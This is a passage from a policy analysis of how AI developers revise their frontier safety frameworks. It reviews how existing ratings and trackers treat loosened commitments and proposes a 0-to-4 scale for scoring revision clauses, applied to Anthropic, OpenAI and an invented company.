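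Lawyers disagree about whether a country may lower its pledge under the Paris Agreement. The agreement does not explicitly ban this, and some of the American officials who negotiated it have said it allows changes in either direction. Others think a weaker pledge contradicts the stated purpose of an adjustment. The first Trump administration debated the question in 2017 and chose to leave the agreement rather than lower its pledge. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A country can always leave if it finds even a soft rule too restrictive, and a developer can abandon a voluntary framework for the same reason.

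Brazil weakened its pledge less conspicuously, by changing the baseline. It had promised to cut its emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030. In December 2020 it kept that percentage but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. This raised the emissions allowed in 2030 from about 1.2 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion. Scientists had good reasons to revise the old estimate, but Brazil could have kept the original limit by raising the percentage to about 57%.

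Campaigners objected, young activists sued, and in 2023 a new government restored the target of 1.2 billion tonnes. Mexico also raised its baseline in 2020 while keeping the same percentage target. Greenpeace challenged this in a Mexican court, which suspended the new pledge in 2021. The international rule didn't stop either country from making these changes, but critics at home could cite it as a standard, and in Mexico a court could act on it.

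The agreement has been even less successful at enforcing its schedule. According to the news site Carbon Brief, around 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, though many submitted theirs later. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the agreement and how much to cheaper solar power and batteries.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

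The NRC can refuse a weaker emergency plan because it has its own standards for these plans. An AI law that only banned developers from weakening their frameworks would set no such minimum. A company that began with many promises would need permission to drop one, even if a competitor complied by making only a few and keeping them. Knowing this, most developers would promise less. The EU's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework comes closest to an outside minimum, but it depends heavily on what other developers already do, so the minimum could fall if they all loosened their frameworks together.

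A regulator would also need enough expertise to tell whether a change loosened the policy. NRC staff have studied similar reactors for decades, and they can still spend months on a licence amendment. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that waiting for approval would have delayed useful changes too, such as the one that let its trustees request external reviews. Requiring approval only for changes that loosen the policy would avoid some of that delay, but someone would first have to decide which changes those were.

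Poor measurement does the most damage here. Officials can measure selenium in water and estimate how quickly spent fuel heats up. But in AI, METR's researchers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own research threshold, even after examining its private data. Nobody can say whether the company's redefinition of its weapons threshold in May 2026 made the public safer. Brazil's pledge had the same problem, even though everyone agreed to count in tonnes.

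Some American legislators want to establish assessors who could develop this expertise. Under *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill whose text dates from July 2026, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. That goes further than SB 53, under which a developer can have a weak framework and still comply fully. The assessors would still need a way to tell a safe threshold from an unsafe one, and at present they would have to get much of the evidence from the developers they were assessing.

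## How do existing ratings score revision clauses?

Existing ratings give developers almost no credit for a good revision clause, and a developer can sometimes use the clause to drop a safeguard without its rating changing. Most raters grade a framework's text as it stands on one date, so a company that deletes a promise scores the same as one that never made it. Raters who look at changes sometimes mark a company down for removing a number that didn't work. A few trackers compare versions directly. This reveals far more loosened commitments, but it still doesn't show whether the developer was correcting a mistake or escaping a commitment.

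### What a promise to revise is worth

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues explicitly lists revision as one of four indicators of robustness, along with safety margins, redundancies and stress testing. Robustness is one of seven criteria that graders mark from A to F. For an A, a framework must leave only marginal room for improvement on the criterion, and the developer's effort must clearly match the stakes. Ideally, the framework would also state the conditions under which it is valid and the points at which the developer must update it before continuing development or deployment. Magic's benchmark trigger came close to this, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's current clauses don't.

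However, a grader would rarely have to say so, because Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria rather than all 21 indicators, which would often take too long. They set no weights. If a grader weighted the criteria equally, and the indicators within each criterion equally, revision would count for about 3.6% of the total. The revision indicator also doesn't distinguish between changes that loosen a framework and changes that tighten it.

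Loosening a framework could even raise some of its grades. Another of the seven criteria is feasibility, or how easily the company can meet its commitments, and a company that drops its hardest commitment makes its framework more feasible. Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders might multiply a framework's scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Suppose a framework scores 3 for effectiveness and 2 for adherence. If the company drops a safeguard it was struggling to provide, those scores might become 2 and 3, and the product of the two would still be 6.

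Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The study succeeds the 2024 ratings by SaferAI, where the team worked. The earlier ratings also counted documents such as research papers, while the new study covers only the frameworks. None of the 65 criteria is about revision. "Continuous updates of the framework" appears only as one example of a strong risk culture, alongside training and safety drills. Risk culture makes up a third of a category worth 10% of governance, which is a quarter of the total, so a perfect score on risk culture would add only about 0.8 percentage points to a framework's total.

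A separate criterion, worth about 0.6 points, covers whether a developer has a way to add risks it discovers after release. Revision clauses are supposed to allow this kind of learning, but most companies scored close to zero.

| Company | Overall score | Risk culture | Adding risks found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 25% |
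| Meta | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

The best scores for risk culture had little to do with updating. NVIDIA scored 75% mainly for safety drills and for making risk part of its engineers' daily work, and Anthropic scored 50% for security training. Meta scored 75% in the last column for its willingness to add new kinds of risk to its assessments.

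Stelling and colleagues gave some credit for revision procedures under other headings. Microsoft's reviews every six months helped it score 90% for describing its governance, a criterion worth 0.4 points. Anthropic's practice of consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust about policy changes helped it score 75% for oversight from outside the board, which is worth 2.5 points. But no criterion covers how much notice a company gives of a change, whether it explains the change, or whether it publishes a redline.

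### What a weakened text costs

A company can still lose points for loosening its framework if the new text is weaker on one of the 65 criteria. Google DeepMind and xAI both updated their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study. Google DeepMind lost points for removing the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI research in its September 2025 update, and for replacing the names of three governance bodies with "appropriate governance function". xAI lost points because its August 2025 update changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and withdrew a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

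These deductions reflect how weak the new text was, and xAI would have scored the same if the August version had been its first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without changelogs and stated reasons, and that this may matter most when a change comes close to an important deployment decision. But their criteria don't cover changelogs or timing. An updated version of the study cites the long explanation that accompanied Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as a sign that developers can be more open, but still scores Anthropic on version 2.2.

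The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on reviewers' judgement. Seven experts assessed nine companies in six domains, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators based on SaferAI's: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. None of them is about revision. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the Institute averaged their grades on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

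The reviewers paid a lot of attention to changed commitments. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause. Yet Anthropic's framework received the highest grade in that domain, a B-, ahead of OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C) and Meta (C-). The grade and the criticism may be consistent, because the reviewers graded companies against absolute standards and praised Anthropic's detailed thresholds and its external reviews of Risk Reports, which it introduced in the same rewrite as the retreat.

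It is unclear how much the rewrite lowered Anthropic's grades. The company's overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the summer results table omits the earlier grades for each domain, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Averaging would also hide most of one reviewer's disapproval. If five reviewers graded the frameworks and one took a full letter off Anthropic's grade because of the rewrite, the company's average for the domain would fall by 0.2 points and its overall score by 0.03.

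The comments may have done more damage than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) based its headline on the broken pledges, and someone who read only the headline would probably not guess that Anthropic had kept its C+.

### How dropping a safeguard can raise a score

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, start with identical frameworks that score 20% on the 65 criteria. Each framework lists ten safeguards against misuse in enough detail to earn 50% on the criterion for defining them. Alder never changes its framework. Birch adds a promise to review its framework every year, and at the first review it deletes a rule requiring staff to check any account its filters flag.

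A grader could reasonably leave Birch's score for safeguards at 50%, because nine of the ten safeguards remain and the next step down on the scale is 25%. The grader might also raise Birch's score for risk culture from 10% to 25% because Birch promises annual review. That would add 15 × 0.25 × 0.10 × ⅓, or about 0.1 points, to Birch's total. Birch would then have 20.1% and Alder 20%, so they would tie after rounding, even though Birch has dropped a safeguard.

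A stricter grader might lower Birch's score for safeguards to 25%. Birch would then lose about 0.7 points and finish half a point behind Alder. So the scheme can penalize a large loosening of commitments, but a company that removes one item at a time may not lose any points for years.

Under the 2024 rubric, Birch would satisfy the revision indicator better than Alder. Birch's credibility grade should fall only if the grader thought the rule Birch deleted had mattered. A Future of Life Institute reviewer who knew about the deletion could mark Birch down as much as they liked.

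### When a rater punishes a correction

Raters also make the opposite mistake, as when Anthropic scored lower for dropping a numerical safety buffer that it couldn't justify. Stelling and colleagues say they would have scored its escalation procedures higher if it had kept details from its 2023 policy, including the buffer. A rise from 50% to 75% on that criterion would have added 0.4 points to Anthropic's total.

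The same preference for numbers led SaferAI to lower Anthropic's rating in October 2024, even though that rewrite moved the burden of proof onto the company. A precise rule is easier to grade than a vague one, but it isn't always safer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework contains a commitment and can't judge its quality, so a developer could do well on their criteria with thresholds set too high to catch anything.

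Raters can also get the facts of a revision wrong. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for weakening its rules on insider threats in May 2025 and for not justifying the change, although Anthropic's changelog justified it at length. In their summary, they also seem to mistake the insiders that Anthropic excluded from its security standard for the ones it promised to guard against.

Reviewers with more discretion have a different problem, because their opinion of a promise can affect how they grade its removal. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments", though some of the harshest critics of Anthropic's rewritten framework thought the old promise was unworkable. Karnofsky feared that reactions like the institute's would discourage companies from admitting mistakes.

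### Counting changes and broken promises

Comparing versions avoids some of these problems. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's trigger, its strength or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

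Readers would miss 64% of material changes. In roughly half of those cases, the company had mentioned the general kind of commitment that changed, but not the direction or substance of the change. In the rest, which were 30% of all material changes, it had given no indication of the change. Readers would miss more of the weakened commitments (70%) than of the strengthened ones (52%).

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
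|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
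| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

By these counts, Google DeepMind's September 2025 update weakened more than twice as many existing commitments as it strengthened, although its best-known changes were new protections, such as the threshold for harmful manipulation. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had removed a numerical value from one of them.

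Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The share falls to about 48% if new commitments are included. Both figures count each change once, so deleting the promise to pause weighs as much as deleting a minor reporting duty.

Zhu's coding rules lean slightly towards rating commitments as weakened. If a company loosens a commitment in one respect and tightens it in another, Zhu counts it as weakened. Anthropic's May 2026 change to its weapons threshold would count as a weakening under this rule, even though the new threshold covers less destructive weapons than the old one. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it survives only in a companion document, even if the move makes it legally enforceable. Excluding the mixed changes would lower the weakened share from 75% to 70%, while excluding the moved commitments would leave it at 75%.

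A bigger worry is that Claude models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed much better on the direction in which commitments had changed, so the findings on direction are more reliable than the 64% figure.

Perversely, the measure also leaves out companies that publish no account of their revisions, such as xAI. If xAI's 88 changes counted as unannounced, the overall omission rate would rise from 64% to about 71%. A company that publishes a redline automatically gets a perfect score, however much it weakens its framework. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, which only someone who had saved the old file could have noticed. Two of the replacements contained material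 changes.

Comparing texts can't reveal that a company has ignored its own rules. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a tracker called Watchtower that covers apparent violations as well as edits. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. It lists GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks, as an evasion of the rules, because it says the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hadn't changed the framework, so a rater who graded only its text would have had no reason to lower the score.

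Other trackers are harder to turn into a rating. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders. This is useful evidence about particular companies, but it can't show how often a company keeps its promises. ConductAtlas (2026) logs edits to company policies and labels their severity. In September it recorded a change to the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that only removed a "Loading…" message and similar formatting. It correctly labelled the change low severity, but someone still has to sort such edits from the ones that matter.

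| Scheme | What it covers | What happens after a loosening | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | Mainly the text, with some conduct if graders carry out an audit | Graders may lower the grade for credibility | The direction of a change |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text only | The score falls if the new wording is much weaker | Conduct, and most small deletions |
| Future of Life Institute | The text, conduct and public statements | Each reviewer decides | A published penalty that others can check |
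| Zhu | Successive texts and the company's account of them | The change adds one to a count | Conduct, and whether the change was justified |
| The Midas Project | Edits and apparent violations | The tracker logs the case | A common scale for comparing companies |

### The thresholds xAI removed

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August it published the final framework without the thresholds. xAI could say that it had never formally adopted them, and it may have decided they were bad. But this revision especially needed an explanation, and xAI didn't publish one.

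None of the three ratings gave xAI a lower score because the model came before the August update. Stelling and colleagues mention the sequence in a footnote, but the deductions they list for the update are for vaguer wording and less external testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", but they were judging the later text. Zhu counted 17 weakened commitments between February and August, but didn't record whether a model had already crossed any of the old thresholds.

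## Which conditions separate adaptation from escape, and how should a rubric score them?

A condition on revisions separates learning from escape only if an honest developer can meet it more easily than one trying to avoid a duty. The three conditions that seem to do this best require the developer to publish checkable reasons before loosening a commitment, get approval from people who don't profit from the change, and keep models already in training under the old rule. A developer could still get around each of them, and none matters much if the framework promises very little. On this reference's proposed scale, Anthropic's and OpenAI's current revision clauses each score below 1 out of 4, though both companies have sometimes done more than their clauses require.

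### Showing what changed and why

A redline shows which words changed, but readers also need to know how the changes affect what the developer must do. The developer could show this by applying the old and new texts to the same set of cases and publishing both sets of results. If the old text required action in any case where the new text doesn't, the revision loosens the requirements in that case, even if it tightens them in others.

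Anthropic's May 2026 change to its weapons threshold added less destructive weapons but dropped models that can't replace a specialist. Two cases, one for each difference, would have revealed this trade-off. Anthropic did rule on a comparable case in July, when it explained in its changelog that steady progress would not cross the threshold for automated research.

Companies' own summaries are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by announcing a sharper focus on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. That may be fair, but the opening gives no indication that a model's ability to persuade could no longer block its release.

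Publishing cases takes little effort. The main weakness is that the developer would choose them, so outsiders should be able to submit some too. Cases also work badly for rules that depend on judgement, because two texts that give the same answer on paper could still be applied differently. Anthropic, for example, now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

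The developer should also explain what it has learned since it wrote the old rule, in enough detail that someone could show it to be wrong. California and the EU already require reasons, but not reasons this specific. When Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, it argued that the "relatively small number" of employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Publishing even a rough range for that number would have let outsiders test the argument. Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, and good writing can make a bad change sound reasonable, so reasons are most useful when someone independent can check them.

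A scheduled review addresses the opposite failure, in which a developer leaves a bad rule in place. The developer needs to publish the result even if nothing changes. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so a review of the April 2025 text was due by April 2026. The text stayed the same and OpenAI does not appear to have published a result, so outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing to change or skipped the review. California's law has the same gap, because a developer that changes nothing doesn't have to publish a result.

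A published review would also make developers defend their omissions. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Anthropic could explain that choice in a page of the review, and critics could then dispute the explanation.

Scheduled reports sometimes reveal problems that outsiders didn't know to ask about. The same Risk Report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic might have disclosed this anyway, but the schedule set a deadline. However, annual reviews could turn into boilerplate.

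### Getting someone else to agree

Anthropic makes a good case for independent approval in its own policy, though it hasn't applied the idea to amendments of that policy. It recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, preferably under government rules that cover the whole industry. It suggests that independent bodies could enforce standards through voluntary arrangements until such rules exist.

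Anthropic has also written a usable test of independence for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can have close personal ties to its staff. Any director who owns Anthropic shares would fail this test. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) come closer to passing, since they aren't allowed to hold the company's stock directly.

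Independent approval would stop managers from trading a safeguard for revenue on their own authority, but it could also block good changes. In the small model earlier, review made revision worthwhile only if the reviewer approved good changes much more often than bad ones. Independent trustees wouldn't meet that condition if they knew too little to tell good changes from bad ones.

Boards and trusts may not be independent in practice either. Trustees who depend on management for their briefings will tend to see a change the way management does. The LTBT didn't request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, which might mean the trustees were satisfied or that they were passive.

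Outsiders could better judge the trustees' independence if the trustees published their votes and dissents and could hire their own advisers. One published refusal would be good evidence of independence, while a long run of approvals proves less because managers may have dropped the proposals they expected the trustees to refuse.

Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing expertise. Alaga and colleagues recommend that independent experts review a framework while the developer drafts it and at every update. Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports and its compliance with procedures, but not of amendments.

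METR's recent work for Anthropic suggests workable terms for reviewing amendments. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers therefore learned how much of the argument rested on evidence they couldn't see.

Few organisations can do this work, and those that want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. GovAI argues that Anthropic could help more of them form by committing to work with them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has shown some support for this. In November he included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They would be well placed to review a proposal to loosen the company's commitments, if Anthropic showed it to them before the board voted.

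### Taking away the reward for a late change

Suppose every loosening took effect 30 days after publication. Anthropic published its narrower rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, so it would have had to meet the old standard for the model's first 22 days or release the model three weeks later. The waiting period would have cost it very little if its security already met the old standard, but three weeks of sales if it didn't. A waiting period is useful because it costs a developer most when the developer is about to break the rule.

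The delay would also give employees a chance to object in public. Anthropic promises that its contracts won't stop staff from raising safety concerns, and it has an internal channel for reporting breaches of the policy. But a bad amendment that the board properly approved isn't a breach, so the channel may not cover it.

Nobody seems to have proposed a waiting period for AI frameworks. This report suggests 30 days because Anthropic already asks reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly within that time. A review of the same length could take place during the wait without adding further delay.

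A developer that can forecast its own models would publish the change a month earlier. A stronger condition would keep the old rule in force for every model whose main training run began before the developer published the change. Since training usually takes a long time, the developer would have to plan its escape much further ahead. No one appears to have advocated this in print for AI either, though Morgan's carbon storage proposal protected existing licences in a similar way.

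The date a training run began is a better basis for forbidding loosening than whether a model is near a threshold, because the date is much harder to dispute. Developers can't always tell when a model is near a threshold. In its filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, as Zinner found. A developer would also have a reason not to admit that it was near a threshold, much as GovAI says Anthropic had a reason not to declare thresholds under its old policy.

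Under this condition, Anthropic would have had to judge its models of 15 July 2026 by the April definition of automated research, not the one it adopted on 8 July. It would probably have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders wouldn't have had to work that out themselves.

The condition has a substantial drawback, because developers often discover that a rule is mistaken when they first apply it to a real model. A company might have to hold back a safe model because of a bad test. Independent approvers should therefore be able to waive the condition if an outside reviewer agrees that the old rule was wrong. Developers could also try to avoid the condition by building a new model on top of an old one and disputing when its training began.

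### Proving that a new safeguard is as good

A developer that replaces a safeguard should have to show that the new one is at least as strong. American nuclear plants must show something similar before they change an emergency plan without first getting permission. Anthropic promises that its protections against the simpler biological and chemical weapons will be "equally or more robust" over time, but it doesn't specify what would prove that.

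Whether a developer can make a change may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an old filter stopped 940 of 1,000 test attacks, and a cheaper one stops 930 of another 1,000. Allowing for chance, the new filter could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points worse to 1 point better. If the developer must show that the new filter is no more than 2 points worse, these results aren't enough, and the developer has to run more tests. But if critics must show that the new filter is worse at all, they can't do so with these results, and the developer can go ahead.

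The developer should bear the burden of proof because it has the data and gains from the cheaper filter. But some safeguards are hard to measure in this way. Nobody can run 1,000 realistic attempts by employees to steal a model, so a developer replacing its insider controls would have to rely on expert judgement. The comparison must also cover where each safeguard runs, because even a filter that stops 95% of attacks gives no protection in conversations it doesn't screen.

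### When delay does harm

A slow procedure can keep a harmful rule in force. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff. If it had discovered that someone was leaking them, waiting 30 days before limiting access would have been foolish.

Changes that tighten a commitment shouldn't have to wait, and emergency changes that loosen one could take effect at once and then expire. For example, Anthropic could have restricted the reports immediately, announced that it had done so, and had 60 days to get the change through the ordinary procedure. If it failed, the old rule would have returned. Trade law uses temporary escapes like this, but nobody appears to have proposed them for AI frameworks.

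Expiry makes emergency changes much less attractive to a developer that wants to drop a rule permanently. The developer could still declare one emergency after another, as some governments do to suspend human rights year after year. It therefore shouldn't be able to renew an emergency change on the same facts. A competitor's launch shouldn't count as an emergency either, because launches happen most months.

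### When strict rules reward weak promises

Developers write their own frameworks, so the easiest way to avoid strict rules on loosening commitments is to promise little from the start. This is the most serious objection to all nine conditions, and it has no complete answer.

Time limits would help a little. A developer that isn't sure it can keep a promise indefinitely could make it for 12 months, and letting it lapse on the stated date would not count as loosening it. Developers can also keep ambitious goals separate from commitments, as Anthropic does with its Roadmap. Competition may sometimes lead developers to strengthen their promises. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at no greater cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

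Vague frameworks are a related problem, because a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" can change its practices without revising its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, makes a milder criticism, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

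A grade for a revision clause therefore has to depend on how much the framework commits to. Otherwise a company could get full marks for carefully protecting meaningless promises.

### A scale from 0 to 4

The following scale is this reference's proposal. It grades the clause's text and the developer's record separately, because a new chief executive could inherit a good record and a clause that allows almost anything.

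To grade the text, a grader takes these steps:

1. Give the clause 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the nine conditions, then multiply the total by 4/18 to get a score from 0 to 4.
2. Limit the score to 1 if the developer can loosen a commitment without publishing both the new text and its reasons by the day the change takes effect.
3. Count how many of four things the framework specifies clearly enough for an outsider to recognise a breach: the threshold, the test, the safeguard, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. The final score can't be higher than this number.

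The grader should count those four things separately for each danger, since a framework may be specific about biological weapons and vague about everything else.

| Condition | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of texts | A list of differences | Old and new texts applied to the same published cases |
| Reasons | For some loosenings, or only afterwards | Checkable reasons for every loosening, by the day it takes effect |
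| Independent approval | Independent people must be consulted | They must approve every loosening |
| Waiting period | Less than 30 days | At least 30 days for every loosening |
| Models in training | The old rule applies to some of them | It applies to all of them, unless independent approvers waive it |
| Replacement safeguards | A promise of equal strength for some safeguards | Proof of equal strength for all of them |
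| Outside review | Of some amendments | Of every loosening, with public comments |
| Scheduled review | A review with no published result | A published result, even if nothing changes |
| Emergency changes | They expire but can be renewed | They expire unless they pass the ordinary procedure |

The limit in step 2 is severe because the other conditions depend on the developer disclosing the change and the reason for it. Employees can't object to a change they haven't heard about, and a reviewer can't test a reason that the developer hasn't given.

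### Scoring three clauses

The examples here are the revision clauses in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the framework of an invented company called Cedar. Cedar's clause reads, in full, "We will review this framework at least once a year." Its framework is otherwise as specific as OpenAI's.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cedar |
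|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of texts | 1: it must record the differences | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 0 | 1: it must confirm and acknowledge a reduction prompted by a rival | 0 |
| Independent approval | 1: the board must consult the LTBT | 0: leadership decides | 0 |
| Waiting period | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement safeguards | 1: it promises equal strength against some weapons | 0 | 0 |
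| Outside review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled review | 0 | 1: yearly | 1: yearly |
| Emergency changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **1** |
| **Score out of 4** | **0.7** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

All three companies can loosen a commitment without giving reasons, so none could score above 1, but their scores are already lower than that.

For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each specify two of the four things in step 3. Anthropic describes the threshold and the safeguards, but not a test or what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI describes the threshold and bars release without sufficient safeguards, but lets its staff choose the test and decide how strong the safeguards must be. However much either company improved its revision clause, it couldn't score above 2 without committing to more of the four.

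The scores are low even though the scale requires nothing unusual. Anthropic could publish checkable reasons for every loosening, wait 30 days before each one takes effect, and require the LTBT's approval instead of only consulting it. These changes would add 5 points and raise its score to 1.8, and none of them would require anyone outside the company to do anything new.

Removing one condition at a time from the improved clause shows how much each contributes. The table also includes an ideal clause, which meets all nine conditions and belongs to a framework that specifies all four things in step 3.

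| Clause | Points | Score before limits | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's clause with the three changes | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Without the LTBT's approval (consultation only) | 7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Without the waiting period | 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Without the reasons | 6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Ideal clause | 18 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ideal clause without the waiting period | 16 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Ideal clause without the reasons | 16 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
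| Ideal clause in a framework that specifies none of the four things | 18 | 4.0 | 0 |

The scale weights the nine conditions equally, which is simple but surely wrong, since a waiting period probably does more to prevent escape than a yearly review. Doubling the weight of reasons, independent approval and the waiting period would leave Anthropic at 0.7 and Cedar at 0.2 and raise OpenAI to 0.5, so this reweighting makes little difference to these three scores.

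### Scoring the record

The record gets one point for each of four questions, with half points for mixed answers:

- Did the developer announce its loosenings?
- Did it give reasons that outsiders could check?
- Did it avoid loosening a rule shortly before the rule would have applied to a new model?
- When a model reached a threshold, did it apply the rules in force?

Anthropic has announced its changes unevenly since the start of 2025. It published a redline for its change on insiders, but dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its framework in February 2026 without explaining why. Its reasons have ranged from detailed to half a sentence, so it gets half a point for announcing changes and half a point for explaining them. It gets nothing for timing, because its narrower rule on insiders first applied to a model eight days after the change.

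The last question is harder. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out that they were necessary, and in November 2026 it declared that it had crossed its research threshold. But its filters didn't run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Half a point seems fair, for a total of 1.5.

OpenAI gets the same total. It announced that it would stop tracking persuasion and explained why, but its list of changes didn't mention that it had narrowed its duty to test fine-tuned models. It therefore gets half a point each for announcements and reasons. It gets nothing for timing, since it released o3 the day after it dropped the persuasion rule.

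OpenAI handled Astra better, applying its existing Critical threshold even after announcing a rewrite of the framework. But The Midas Project argues that OpenAI ignored its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI gets half a point here too.

A zero for timing doesn't mean the developer acted in bad faith, because honest changes often come late too. A developer could avoid the zero by still applying the old rule to the new model.

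Cedar has no record, so graders should leave its score blank instead of giving it a zero. xAI would score zero for its August 2025 revision because it removed thresholds that Grok 4 had already exceeded and published no account of the change. A grader who thinks a draft framework isn't a commitment might reasonably leave this revision out.

The record should also include reinterpretations and new tests that change what a rule requires. Otherwise, developers will use them to avoid the conditions on revisions. Graders will still miss many of these changes because Anthropic, for one, doesn't have to publish its interpretations.

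### Where careful graders would disagree

A sceptical grader might give Anthropic no points for consulting the LTBT, since the board can ignore the trustees' advice, and none for its promise on replacement safeguards, which covers only one kind of danger and requires no proof. Anthropic would then have 1 point and a score of 0.2, the same as Cedar's.

A generous grader might give Anthropic a second point for its comparisons because it often publishes redlines, though a strict grader would object that the clause doesn't require them. The generous grader could also give a point for outside review, because the LTBT can request a review of any section of a Risk Report and the August 2026 report had a section on changes to the policy. Anthropic would then have 5 points, which convert to 1.1, and the limit in step 2 lowers that to 1.0.

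A grader could also give OpenAI partial credit for promising equal strength, which would tie it with Anthropic at 3 points. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, it must assess that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But that assessment gets easier to pass as the rival gets more careless, so 0 still seems the better mark on equal strength.

Reasonable graders could therefore place Anthropic anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, and a difference of a few tenths between two companies means very little. The limits are more reliable, because graders should usually agree on whether a clause requires reasons.

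Alaga and colleagues suggest handling such disagreements with a Delphi study. Experts independently grade each framework, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can then change their grades. This would catch simple mistakes, such as overlooking a promise in a footnote. But it takes a lot of time, and graders may move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. Publishing the range of grades alongside the average would at least show readers when two companies are too close to rank.
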